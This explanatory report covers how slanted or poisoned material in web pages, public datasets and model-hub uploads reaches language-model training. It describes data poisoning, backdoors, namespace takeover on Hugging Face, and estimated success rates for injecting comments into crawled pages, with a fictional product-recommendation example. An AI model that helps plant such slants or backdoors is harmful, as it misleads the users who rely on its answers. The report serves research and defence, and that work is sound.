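# Narrative seeding through open datasets, model hubs and public repositories

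## What is narrative seeding, and how can a public contribution end up inside a model?

Narrative seeding is the practice of publishing material to get AI models trained on it to repeat a chosen account of a person, country, company or event, or to favour a chosen side. The material may be a web page, a file of example questions and answers, or a finished model that other people download and build on. Seeding is possible because developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) gather much of their training text from the public web and from collections that strangers put online. Anyone who can publish online can therefore try to influence a future model without access to the developer's computers.

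Security researchers treat narrative seeding as part of data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to change the trained model's behaviour. Many poisoners only want the model to work badly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from adversaries who want to use a future model to reach its users with particular claims, narratives or recommendations, which is the goal of narrative seeding. The seeded text can be false, or true but one-sided.

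Successful seeding gives a model a slant, meaning a measurable tilt in its answers towards one account or side. The term applies whatever the cause, so a slant alone is not evidence that anyone planted it.

### What narrative seeding is not

Some file formats for storing models can carry code that runs when a person loads the file. This is an ordinary computer-security problem, and scanning the file or choosing a safer format does much to solve it. A seeded dataset contains only sentences, so a malware scanner has nothing to detect. Hershkovitz (2026) makes the same distinction in *Data Poisoning Primer*, explaining that the poisoner manipulates what the model learns from and leaves the system's code and network alone.

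Retrieval is easy to mistake for seeding. A chatbot with a search tool can fetch pages when a user asks a question and compose its answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a page affects answers only while the search tool keeps finding it. Training on a page does change the weights, and deleting the page afterwards does not reverse the change.

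Text supplied to a model alongside a question can still change its answers considerably. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2024 about 251 disputed territories and supplied them with articles from the claimant countries' state media. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles they were given, without any retraining. Anyone who suspects that a model absorbed a slant in training therefore has to test it with the search tool switched off.

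Slant can also arise without anyone intending it, and the text may look just like seeded text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, points out that Russian law suppresses statements that contradict the official line on certain subjects, including LGBT rights. As a result, a developer who crawls Russian-language pages on those subjects in good faith collects one-sided text. The report also cites large-scale manipulation of the web by the Russian state, so a single crawl may contain both kinds of text.

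Li and colleagues counted state-media pages in an open English corpus and found that outlets under government editorial control supplied about 60% of them until mid-2024 and 93% by mid-2025. The researchers attribute the rise to publishers, mostly independent ones, blocking web crawlers, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less. State media of every kind made up well under 1% of the corpus, but the balance within that share shifted substantially without anyone needing to write text for models.

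Intent can also be mixed. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that models may ingest the output of troll farms, organisations that mass-produce deceptive posts. If the troll farms wrote only for human readers, any resulting slant in a model is a by-product. It counts as seeding only if the writers had future models in mind.

### How a language model is made

Most developers say little about their training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones (anyone can download the weights, but the data may stay secret) and the rare fully open ones. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is fully open. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe its data stage by stage in *Olmo 3*, so the paper is a convenient guide to where outsiders' material enters.

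The first stage of training is pretraining, which uses a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. Formally, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. This makes any statement in the corpus slightly more probable as output. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant.

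Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Most were web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many pretraining corpora are built from. The rest included code from GitHub, academic PDFs gathered by Ai2's own crawler, and Wikipedia. People outside Ai2 wrote nearly all of this text. Some of it had also been copied from one dataset to another before Ai2 used it. For example, one set of scientific papers came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken it from another dataset, RedPajama. The record of such copying is called a dataset's data lineage.

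Outsiders also influenced the training data indirectly. Ai2 trained a small classifier to score the quality of web pages, using public datasets that others had released, such as OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat-200k, as examples of good text. It used the scores to help decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. The datasets therefore affected which pages the model was trained on and how often, although this use added none of their own text to the training data.

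The next stage, midtraining, was shorter and used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. Datasets from other groups went directly into this stage, some after filtering or light rewriting. About 5 billion tokens came from a synthetic question-and-answer set in the Nemotron series, and 1.25 billion came from OpenThoughts2, a collection of worked reasoning.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 learned from example conversations, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for good answers. Post-training datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus, and many builders start from public ones. Ai2's earlier project *Tulu 3* (2024) began with a broad survey of public datasets written by paid annotators, real users or other models. Such datasets are usually hosted on a model hub, a public site where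 people share and download models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) lists typical datasets there, including one of about 15,000 question-and-answer records that Databricks employees wrote by hand and a medical one whose answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). It matters for seeding because the teacher's slant may pass to the student through that text.

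After post-training, the developer may release the weights for others to build on. A model made from another model's weights, by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), merging, compressing or attaching an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), is a derivative. This gives outsiders another way to influence models, since someone else may build on a slanted model they upload to a hub. Datasets are reused in the same way. The paper *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), about models for a West African language, breaks down one of Ai2's post-training sets and lists material in it from earlier collections such as FLAN and TableGPT.

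### Two invented contributions

Suppose that a company called Tarnwick makes heat pumps. The company is fictional, and so are the article and the dataset that follow.

An admirer publishes a long web article that calls Tarnwick's pumps the most reliable on the market. Common Crawl may fetch the page. If it does, a developer's software extracts the main text, checks the language, removes duplicates and scores the quality, and any of these steps can eliminate the article. Graf and colleagues multiply the chances of passing each step to get what they call the probability of inclusion, the chance that text placed online ends up in a finished training corpus.

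If the article survives, it makes up perhaps a thousand words among trillions, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "reliable" after "Tarnwick's pumps are". The size of this effect presumably depends on what else the corpus contains about the company. Thousands of other pages describe a famous manufacturer in other ways, while the article may be almost all there is about an obscure one. The base model then goes through post-training, which probably never mentions Tarnwick but may still weaken the effect.

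The second contribution is a dataset of 20,000 questions and answers about home repair, which its maker uploads to a hub. Forty of the answers, or 0.2%, recommend Tarnwick where a neutral adviser would have compared several brands. A developer who wants practical conversations merges the dataset with a dozen others for post-training. The slanted answers make up a much larger fraction of the post-training data than the article did of the pretraining corpus. They also respond to questions written the way users will ask them.

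The 2023 blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data* describes a small, similar experiment in which 100 copies of a single row, also about 0.2% of the total, were added to a popular set of 51,760 questions and answers. The row recommended a fictional app. GPT-2, an early and very small language model, then recommended the app in response to the planted question, rephrasings of it, and even a question about a flight to New York. Ten copies did not consistently have this effect. The evidence is a handful of printed conversations with a model that was weak even in 2023, so it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about current systems. The post's remark about provenance is more relevant today: volunteers copy, edit and pass on such datasets, and few people read every row.

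The effect of a slanted dataset depends largely on what the developer does with the file. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) took several public datasets, kept only the questions and had another model write new answers. That step would remove forty slanted answers, but a question that presupposes Tarnwick's superiority would remain. Even if the developer keeps the answers, later training on preferences may overwrite what the model learned from them, as *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) emphasises. If the slant survives into a released model, it can spread without the dataset, to derivative models through the weights and to student models through distillation.

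He and colleagues also object more broadly that studies of poisoning often assume an attacker can get material into the training data, whereas large developers keep their sources private and clean them heavily. This objection is strongest for post-training sets that a company produces under its own supervision. It is weaker for web text, which outsiders write, and weakest for fully open projects, whose sources and filters anyone can look up. For closed models, outsiders can't test the objection, because they can't check whether a given document got in or whether the filters caught it.

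### Backdoors and standing slants

Much of the research cited on seeding concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular phrase or condition is present. For example, a model might answer normally until a prompt contains a certain odd string of words, and then produce nonsense. The Tarnwick slant needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about heat pumps may encounter it.

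Results about backdoors do not necessarily apply to standing slants. Almost no other text in the training data affects what a model learns to produce after a rare trigger phrase, whereas a claim about a known brand competes with everything else the corpus contains about that brand. Later training on ordinary example conversations will hardly ever include the trigger, but it does shape the ordinary answers in which a slant would appear. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, whatever the model's size, but it does not follow that 250 flattering articles will change a model's answers about a company.

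Graf and colleagues tested planting a preference that needs no trigger. They trained small models on web text mixed with passages favouring one brand over a rival (Boeing over Airbus, for example), then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), the figure rose from 52.5% without the passages to 71.5% when they made up 0.1% of the tokens. Fine-tuning that model into an assistant on clean conversations nearly removed the slant, lowering the figure to 54.0%, against 51.3% for a model never trained on the passages. Earlier work that they cite found that backdoors planted in pretraining can outlast fine-tuning and safety training, though the set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison.

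Conversely, a standing slant that fades is no reassurance about backdoors, and a test that reveals one may miss the other. A tester can look for a slant with ordinary questions, but also needs a baseline, because even the clean models in this experiment were not at exactly 50%. The tester has to discover the trigger to find a backdoor. The two are not always clearly distinct, since a slant that appears only on one narrow subject works rather like a backdoor with that subject as its trigger.

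### Who might want to do it

Governments have a motive, since many already pay for news outlets that present their side to foreign audiences, and a model that repeats the same account reaches people who never open those outlets. Hershkovitz discusses the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites, as one such case. Firms might want models to recommend their products or lower a rival's reputation, much as they already compete for places in search results. Political groups have fought over the wording of Wikipedia articles for years and could naturally extend that contest to a model's answers. Hershkovitz also lists state contractors, criminals, insiders, lone hobbyists, and artists who alter their own images to spoil the training of models that copy their work without permission.

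Some people openly publish texts for future models to learn from. They may want to correct an error about their own field, get a small language better represented, or give models examples of good conduct. If they hope models will repeat their account, they are practicing narrative seeding just as a covert propagandist is, because the term describes an aim and a method and does not require secrecy.

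## How do datasets and models spread across a model hub?

An upload to a model hub affects later models only if other people reuse it. They may merge a dataset into a larger one, fine-tune a model or repackage it, and each of these creates a new item that others can reuse. Most uploads compete with many others. Hugging Face had at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets in September 2026, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. How far a seeded file could spread therefore depends on how people build on each other's work and why they choose one file over another.

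### Building new datasets from old ones

Makers of post-training datasets usually build on earlier ones. They copy rows, reword the questions, or keep the questions and have a stronger model write new answers. No central register records this reuse, and the information is scattered across papers, blog posts and README files (the descriptive pages that accompany uploads).

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to reconstruct the data lineage of popular text datasets from this documentation. They represent lineage as a directed graph in which each point is a dataset and each arrow runs from a source to a dataset made using it. Their program works backwards from a dataset to its sources in four steps.

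1. The program takes a dataset from a queue, skips it if it has already processed it, and checks that it exists on Hugging Face. It uses the upload date or the date of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier, as the release date. Only datasets released after 2020 go further.
2. It downloads the README. One model looks there for links to code repositories, blog posts and papers, and others fetch those documents and strip out irrelevant parts.
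3. Several models then read the collected text and list the sources that the makers actually used. Their instructions tell them to ignore datasets that the makers mention only as tests or for comparison. For each source they record its name, how the makers used it, how confident the model is, and the supporting evidence.
4. Another model merges these lists and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face addresses. It deletes impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and low-confidence claims with no evidence behind them. The remaining sources join the queue, and the program repeats the procedure on each of them.

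Tracing stops at a dataset that has no identifiable sources or dates from before 2020. People review the links for which the models' confidence was low.

The record of how the makers used a source matters a lot for seeding. Copying rows directly preserves everything in them. Having a stronger model write new answers to the old questions preserves only the questions, and using old rows as inspiration for new ones may preserve little beyond the topic. When a README describes a dataset only as "based on" another, the program infers the method from context or records a direct copy by default, so the graph may overstate how much text people copied unchanged.

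Li and colleagues started from 83 datasets with many downloads, likes and citations. They traced the earlier datasets behind them, which produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. The graph's shape varies by subject.

| Domain | Datasets | Average depth | Share with no traced source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% |
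| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% |

The counts add up to more than 430 because some datasets belong to several domains. Some datasets also have much longer ancestries than the averages suggest. For example, the post-training mixture from Ai2's Tulu 3 project has a depth of 8.

A claim about a company or a war would most naturally appear in general-purpose data, where the chains of derived datasets are shortest. The most reused general dataset, FLAN, fed directly into seven others, while the most reused maths dataset fed into nineteen. The long chains in the graph are therefore mostly made up of maths problems. However, large mixtures such as Tulu 3's combine all four domains, so a general dataset can still end up in a model intended mainly for maths.

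We also can't use the graph to estimate how likely a new upload is to spread. Li and colleagues started from popular datasets and looked for their ancestors, so nearly every dataset in the graph was either already popular or reused by somebody. The graph excludes the hub's hundreds of thousands of other datasets, many of which may have no descendants.

### Following test questions from one dataset to another

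Benchmark questions are useful for tracing how text spreads between datasets. Their text is public and its origin is known, so a researcher can search for it in other datasets. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing models, and developers are supposed to keep it out of training data, since a model trained on the questions will get a misleadingly high score.

Omni-MATH is a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics questions. Li and colleagues searched training datasets for 4,406 of them. DeepScaleR, a dataset that draws directly on Omni-MATH, contained 3,502 (79.48%). Big-Math, which also draws on the benchmark, contained 2,554. Caco-1.3M draws on both of these datasets and contained 1,672 of the questions (37.95%), although its makers had not explicitly included Omni-MATH. A developer who read only Caco's list of sources would have had no reason to suspect that the test questions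 were there. If Caco has 1.3 million rows, as its name suggests, the questions make up about 0.13% of them, so browsing a sample would probably not have revealed them either.

This shows how rows get copied between datasets, but not that any narrative has spread this way. Li and colleagues weren't looking for one, and the people who copied these questions presumably wanted good maths problems.

The count includes only exact matches, so it misses reworded questions. It may also overstate copying, because olympiad problems circulate widely and two people can collect the same one independently. A match shows that the text is present, but the evidence for how it got there comes from the documentation. Since there are two documented routes into Caco-1.3M, the match alone doesn't show which one a particular question took.

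A longer chain gives some idea of how much survives repeated reuse. Open-Platypus contained 564 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, another benchmark. OpenHermes-2.5, which drew on Open-Platypus, contained 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which drew on OpenHermes-2.5, contained 371. That is about two thirds of the number in Open-Platypus, though AM-Thinking has 19 recorded sources and some of the questions may have come through another one. Ai2 also later used OpenHermes-2.5 to train its classifier of web-page quality.

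All these counts are based only on questions, so they are limited evidence of slant, which a seeder would often put in the answers. Li and colleagues note that questions tend to stay the same through many rounds of reuse, while the answers depend on which teacher model wrote them.

A separate check for duplicates gives better evidence that whole rows can pass from one dataset to another. It counted rows as duplicates only if the question, any accompanying input and the answer all matched exactly. By this measure, 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. Its makers had included both an older collection, self_instruct, and Alpaca, which itself drew on self_instruct. This could matter for seeding, because a row that arrives by two routes appears twice unless somebody removes the copies, and the number of copies made a difference in the small GPT-2 experiment with the fictional app. Removing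 exact duplicates is simple, but 17 of the 83 starting datasets had redundancy rates above 1%, so makers evidently don't always do it.

Perhaps the most relevant case for factual claims is TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The training dataset UltraFeedback contained 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, although this count again covers only the questions.

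The method depends entirely on what makers disclose, so the program can't recover a link to a source they forget to mention or deliberately conceal. This seriously limits the use of lineage to detect seeding, since a covert seeder would have good reason to leave a revealing source out of the README.

### Model family trees

Models can also be derived from other models, and Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these labels and other information for 1.86 million models, then linked each derivative to its parent to build family trees. The four kinds of derivative are fine-tunes, adapters, merges, and quantizations, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A merge has several parents, so a family that includes one is strictly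 a network rather than a tree.

One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree contained 147 models over five generations. IBM's original had eighteen direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and the remaining 128 models all descended from those two.

More broadly, compressed copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have further descendants. A compressed copy may reach many users, but usually no other models are built from it. A fine-tune that other developers like can become the starting point for dozens of models, even if the person who made it has no connection with the original company. If that person had added a slant, all the later developers would be building on it, perhaps without knowing. The models' family tree doesn't show whether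 the slant would survive further training.

Laufer and colleagues found a family resemblance between related models, but they measured it by comparing text in the models' metadata and model cards (pages that describe each model and are supposed to explain its training, uses and risks). They did not compare the models' answers, so the resemblance isn't evidence that descendants share a slant.

The study shows how quickly information about a model's origins gets lost. Only 67.04% of the models had a card, and those without one were mostly models with no recorded relatives. Models within families almost always had a card, but some cards contained only a few characters, and a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase indicating that software had generated the text. A developer who picks a model several generations down may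 therefore find very little about how it was changed along the way.

In about 15% of parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences, and most of the changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the same agreement. Yet when a Gemma derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. If uploaders drop a licence label they are contractually required to keep, there is little reason to expect them to keep careful records of which datasets they used.

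The family trees also depend on people declaring which model theirs was derived from. If they leave that field blank, the derivative looks like an original model, so the true families are probably larger than the recorded ones.

### Whose models do people actually use?

Most uploads get few downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub, but the remaining 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Only 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the hub, were ever among the 200 most downloaded in a week, and they accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

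Seeders, like well-meaning hobbyists, can easily upload a model but find it hard to get people to use it.

The leading developers have changed considerably. Before late 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. By 2025 their position was marginal, and developers outside the top twenty had more than half. To measure concentration, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

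HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one developer's share of downloads, as a fraction. Ten developers with equal shares give an index of 0.1, and a single developer with the whole market gives 1. The index fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025, as downloads shifted towards the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Together, these two had about 14% of downloads in the most recent year, counting only models released within that year.

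The largest share in that year, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22%. These groups convert models into formats that run more efficiently, and many users download the converted file instead of the original. These users have to trust the repackager as well as the company that trained the model. Longpre and colleagues report no tampering by any of these groups, but a fault or unwanted change in their files would reach many people.

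Researchers can credit a download of a compressed DeepSeek model to the uploader or to DeepSeek. Counting by uploader shows who could have altered the file that people received, while counting by original developer shows whose pretraining the model builds on, including any slant it left behind. Longpre and colleagues use both methods, and a reader interested in seeding needs both counts.

Download shares are only a rough guide to influence over what chatbots say. Many popular models on the hub generate images or sort and search text, and text generators received only about 20% of downloads in 2025. The model with the most direct derivatives in Laufer and colleagues' data was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Download counts also don't measure how widely a model is used, since a company may download it once and serve it to millions of customers.

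It has become harder to find out what popular models were trained on. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose developers disclosed their training data and made it available, but by 2025 the share had fallen to about 39%. Tracing a dataset's ancestry is of limited use without knowing which models trained on it.

There is less evidence on how datasets spread. The nearest equivalent is Li and colleagues' counts of direct reuse, where three mathematics collections lead: hendrycks_math with 19 descendants, gsm8k with 14 and NuminaMath-CoT with 13. The leading general datasets after FLAN were Alpaca with six and a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations with five. Alpaca dates from March 2023, and its continued presence suggests that an early, convenient dataset can stay in circulation long after better ones exist.

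### Who owns the hub?

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would continue to support open models from every developer and would work with competing hardware.

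Nvidia is also a major user of the hub. It has released more than 500 models there and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). Several of its datasets appear in Li and colleagues' graph, and Ai2 used a question-and-answer set from the Nemotron series to train Olmo 3. After the purchase, one company would both supply widely reused material and control the site where people find it, including its search results and its rules on account names. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to use this position to promote a narrative. The US Justice Department has been asking, on competition grounds, whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an essential channel for distributing AI, according to two unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

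### What do people go by when they choose?

People can't read a million rows before downloading a dataset, so they rely on signals such as popularity, rankings and the uploader's name. These signals are useful, but they weren't designed to show whether the data is slanted.

Automated software can inflate download counts. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download an old model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. Such downloads bias raw counts towards models from before 2023. The researchers corrected for this by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, but visitors to the hub see the uncorrected counts. Even a download by a person shows only that they fetched the file. Likes are weaker evidence, since people can like a file without using or reading it.

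Leaderboards seem more rigorous because they involve tests. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai laboratory where Li and colleagues also work, describes a leaderboard for post-training datasets. The team fine-tunes the same small base models on each dataset separately, with the same settings, and compares the results on more than 22 benchmarks of general ability, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The team has tested over 120 datasets this way. Holding everything else constant makes it reasonable to attribute a difference in scores to the data.

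But the team says it judges a dataset's value solely by whether it improves a model's capabilities. The forty answers recommending Tarnwick heat pumps in the fictional home-repair dataset would hardly change a model's score in algebra or programming, so the dataset would rank about as high with them as without them. *OpenDataArena* also includes a safety review and automatic ratings of qualities such as clarity and correctness. These might catch a plainly false answer, but a fluent recommendation of one real product over another could easily pass.

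A more familiar problem, test questions in the training data, can also distort rankings. The leaderboard's benchmarks include Omni-MATH and a version of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and Li and colleagues found questions from both in popular training datasets. Unless the organisers remove the overlap, a dataset may rank higher because it contains the test questions. *OpenDataArena* also favours datasets that already have a minimum number of likes or downloads, and a good ranking presumably brings them more. This may make it hard for a better new dataset to overtake one that became popular early, by whatever means.

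The uploader's name is probably the signal that people trust most. A developer who sees a model from a well-known university or company has good reason to expect competent work. The simplest way to exploit that trust is to register a name that looks like a known organisation's. *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, by the security company Protect AI, describes such organisation accounts on Hugging Face, whose owners could pass off a compromised model as an official release. Careful readers can sometimes spot a look-alike name, but they are much less likely to notice when an organisation's exact name now belongs to someone else.

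A model's address on Hugging Face is the account name followed by the model name, and many programs fetch models by this address alone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group Unit 42, describes how someone else could take over an address. When an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. If the new owner uploaded a model under the old model name, every program that still used the address would fetch the new model.

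Whether users would notice a takeover depends on what the original owner did. If the owner just deleted the account, the address stops working for a while, and the interruption may prompt somebody to investigate. If the owner first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If someone later registers the abandoned name and recreates the model there, the redirect ends and the old address leads to the newcomer's file, with no interruption for users at any point.

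Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned addresses of this kind in thousands of open-source projects and in the model catalogues of two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, they took over an abandoned name and showed that deploying the model listed under it ran their own code. Google's catalogue had marked its models as verified for deployment. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose original owners had disappeared and stopped offering those models for deployment.

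Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the substitution with harmful code. The same method could deliver a model that contains no harmful code and works normally except for slanted answers on one subject. They don't report a case of this, but it would be harder to notice, because the program would keep running and most answers would look the same. Developers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of a model, or by recording a fingerprint of the exact file and refusing any file that doesn't match. Either method ensures that they get the model they originally chose, but not that the original was free of slant.

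## How do documents on web pages and in public repositories reach training corpora?

People choose datasets and models from a hub one at a time, but software collects web pages by the billion and discards most of them. Whether a seeded article reaches a model therefore depends on the rules the software applies. Developers tune these rules differently, though most pipelines have the same main parts.

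### From web page to corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, block them, or put pages behind a login, so no crawl covers the whole web. Common Crawl publishes its crawls as a series of archives that hold each page as the web server sent it. For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, Ettinger and colleagues used 104 archives with pages saved up to the end of 2024. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, published in April 2026, describes a model built with crawls up to October 2025. Anyone who publishes text for future models to learn from can therefore expect to wait at least several months.

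Next, extraction software strips menus, footers and page code, leaving the main text. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but the Turkish project in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) avoids this text because it contains leftover menus.

Simple rules then remove pages that look like junk. Ai2 used a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and dropped pages that were very short, very long, highly repetitive, or full of symbols or common spam phrases. It also used a small classifier to identify each page's language and kept only the English pages. These filters removed 84.6% of the documents.

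Deduplication then took three passes. The first removed exact copies. The second removed near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version. The third removed long passages that recurred across the remaining pages, leaving at least one copy of each.

| Stage of Ai2's web pipeline | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
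| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about one in 80 of the collected documents contributed to the final mix. A text's chance of inclusion is better than that ratio suggests, because deduplication can remove a copy without removing the text itself. Posting the same article on a thousand sites therefore gains a seeder very little. But deduplication compares wording, so it doesn't remove differently written articles that make the same claim.

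Pipelines also differ in which copy of a page they keep. The Turkish project compares each new month of pages with everything it has already collected, so when a page is edited slightly, it presumably keeps the older version. Ai2's method keeps the newer version.

After deduplication, Ai2 sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers using its quality classifier's scores. A page can score well even if it contains false claims. In an example from Graf and colleagues, a page passed every filter after they added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The JoyAI pipeline has additional filters, including a classifier for sensitive content and two fine-tuned language models. Such filters might catch the gravity claim, but a one-sided account of a trade dispute would be much harder to catch.

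Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages in cleaner prose. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a corpus built from Common Crawl, are rephrased text.

### The chance that a comment gets through

Graf and colleagues used Ai2's published tools to estimate the probability of inclusion for text that a stranger adds to someone else's web page. Their method, HalfLife, divides the path into three stages:

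P(inclusion) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to cases that passed the earlier stages. A page is injectable if a stranger can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after crawling and extraction, and it is not filtered if the page then passes all the filters. The result depends on the channel, such as comments or advertisements, and on the developer's pipeline.

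The researchers first applied the method to public comments. They sampled 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the saved copies, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the pipeline. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments. Of the pages containing them, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder scored high enough on quality. Together, the filters therefore let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%. A deduplication filter made no difference to the result. For the whole path:

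0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, slightly more than the product of the stages.

This is the chance that one attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds, not the share of the web that one actor could fill. Ten thousand attempts would put about 13 documents in the corpus, and about 9,660 would fail immediately because the page had no comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus rises to about 4% (0.719 × 0.055).

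Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Ai2's collection. The comparison indicates how large the channel is, but filling it would require attempting a comment on every page in the crawl. A more realistic calculation divides the number of documents wanted by the chance of success. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, and Graf and colleagues estimate that an adversary would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to place that many. They believe automated posting could manage this.

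Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend more on the page it is on than on its wording. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. Survival also did not significantly improve when they had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived. This makes sense because the filters score a page as a whole, and a comment of a few dozen words is usually a small part of it.

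The true figure could be lower because the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators, which would stop many automated comments. The researchers didn't post on live websites, since that could have harmed the sites and their users. In the main test, they instead put their text where a real comment was still up when the crawler arrived. They also posted comments on WordPress sites they had set up themselves and confirmed that the text came through extraction.

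The 3.4% also includes pages where people need an account to comment. In a separate scan, about 23% of pages with comment systems had forms that anyone could use without an account. That scan counted pages differently, so multiplying the two percentages would not reliably estimate the share of all pages with such forms.

The estimate is also specific to one English-language pipeline. Large AI companies may use their own crawlers and filters, so the chance of inclusion in their corpora could be higher or lower. Graf and colleagues suggest that an adversary might more easily supply a large fraction of the text in languages with less of it online. The same number of surviving documents would make up a larger share of a Turkish corpus than of an English one.

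### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues applied HalfLife to programmatic advertisements, which automated exchanges place on websites, and found that the text doesn't reach the corpus at all, even though anyone can pay to place it on thousands of pages.

A page with programmatic advertising arrives with an empty slot, and the visitor's browser runs code that fetches an advertisement to fill it. Common Crawl saves the page without running that code, so it usually misses the advertisement. Of more than a million advertising slots examined on 330,567 saved pages, about 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

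Some crawlers run a page's code, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the advertising slots then filled, but usually with a separate embedded page that the extraction software couldn't read. About 5.6% of the advertising units contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. It consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray program code.

The researchers deliberately excluded sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves as ordinary text. The result therefore gives no reason to think that a crawler would miss a paid article praising Tarnwick's heat pumps.

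### What survives rewriting

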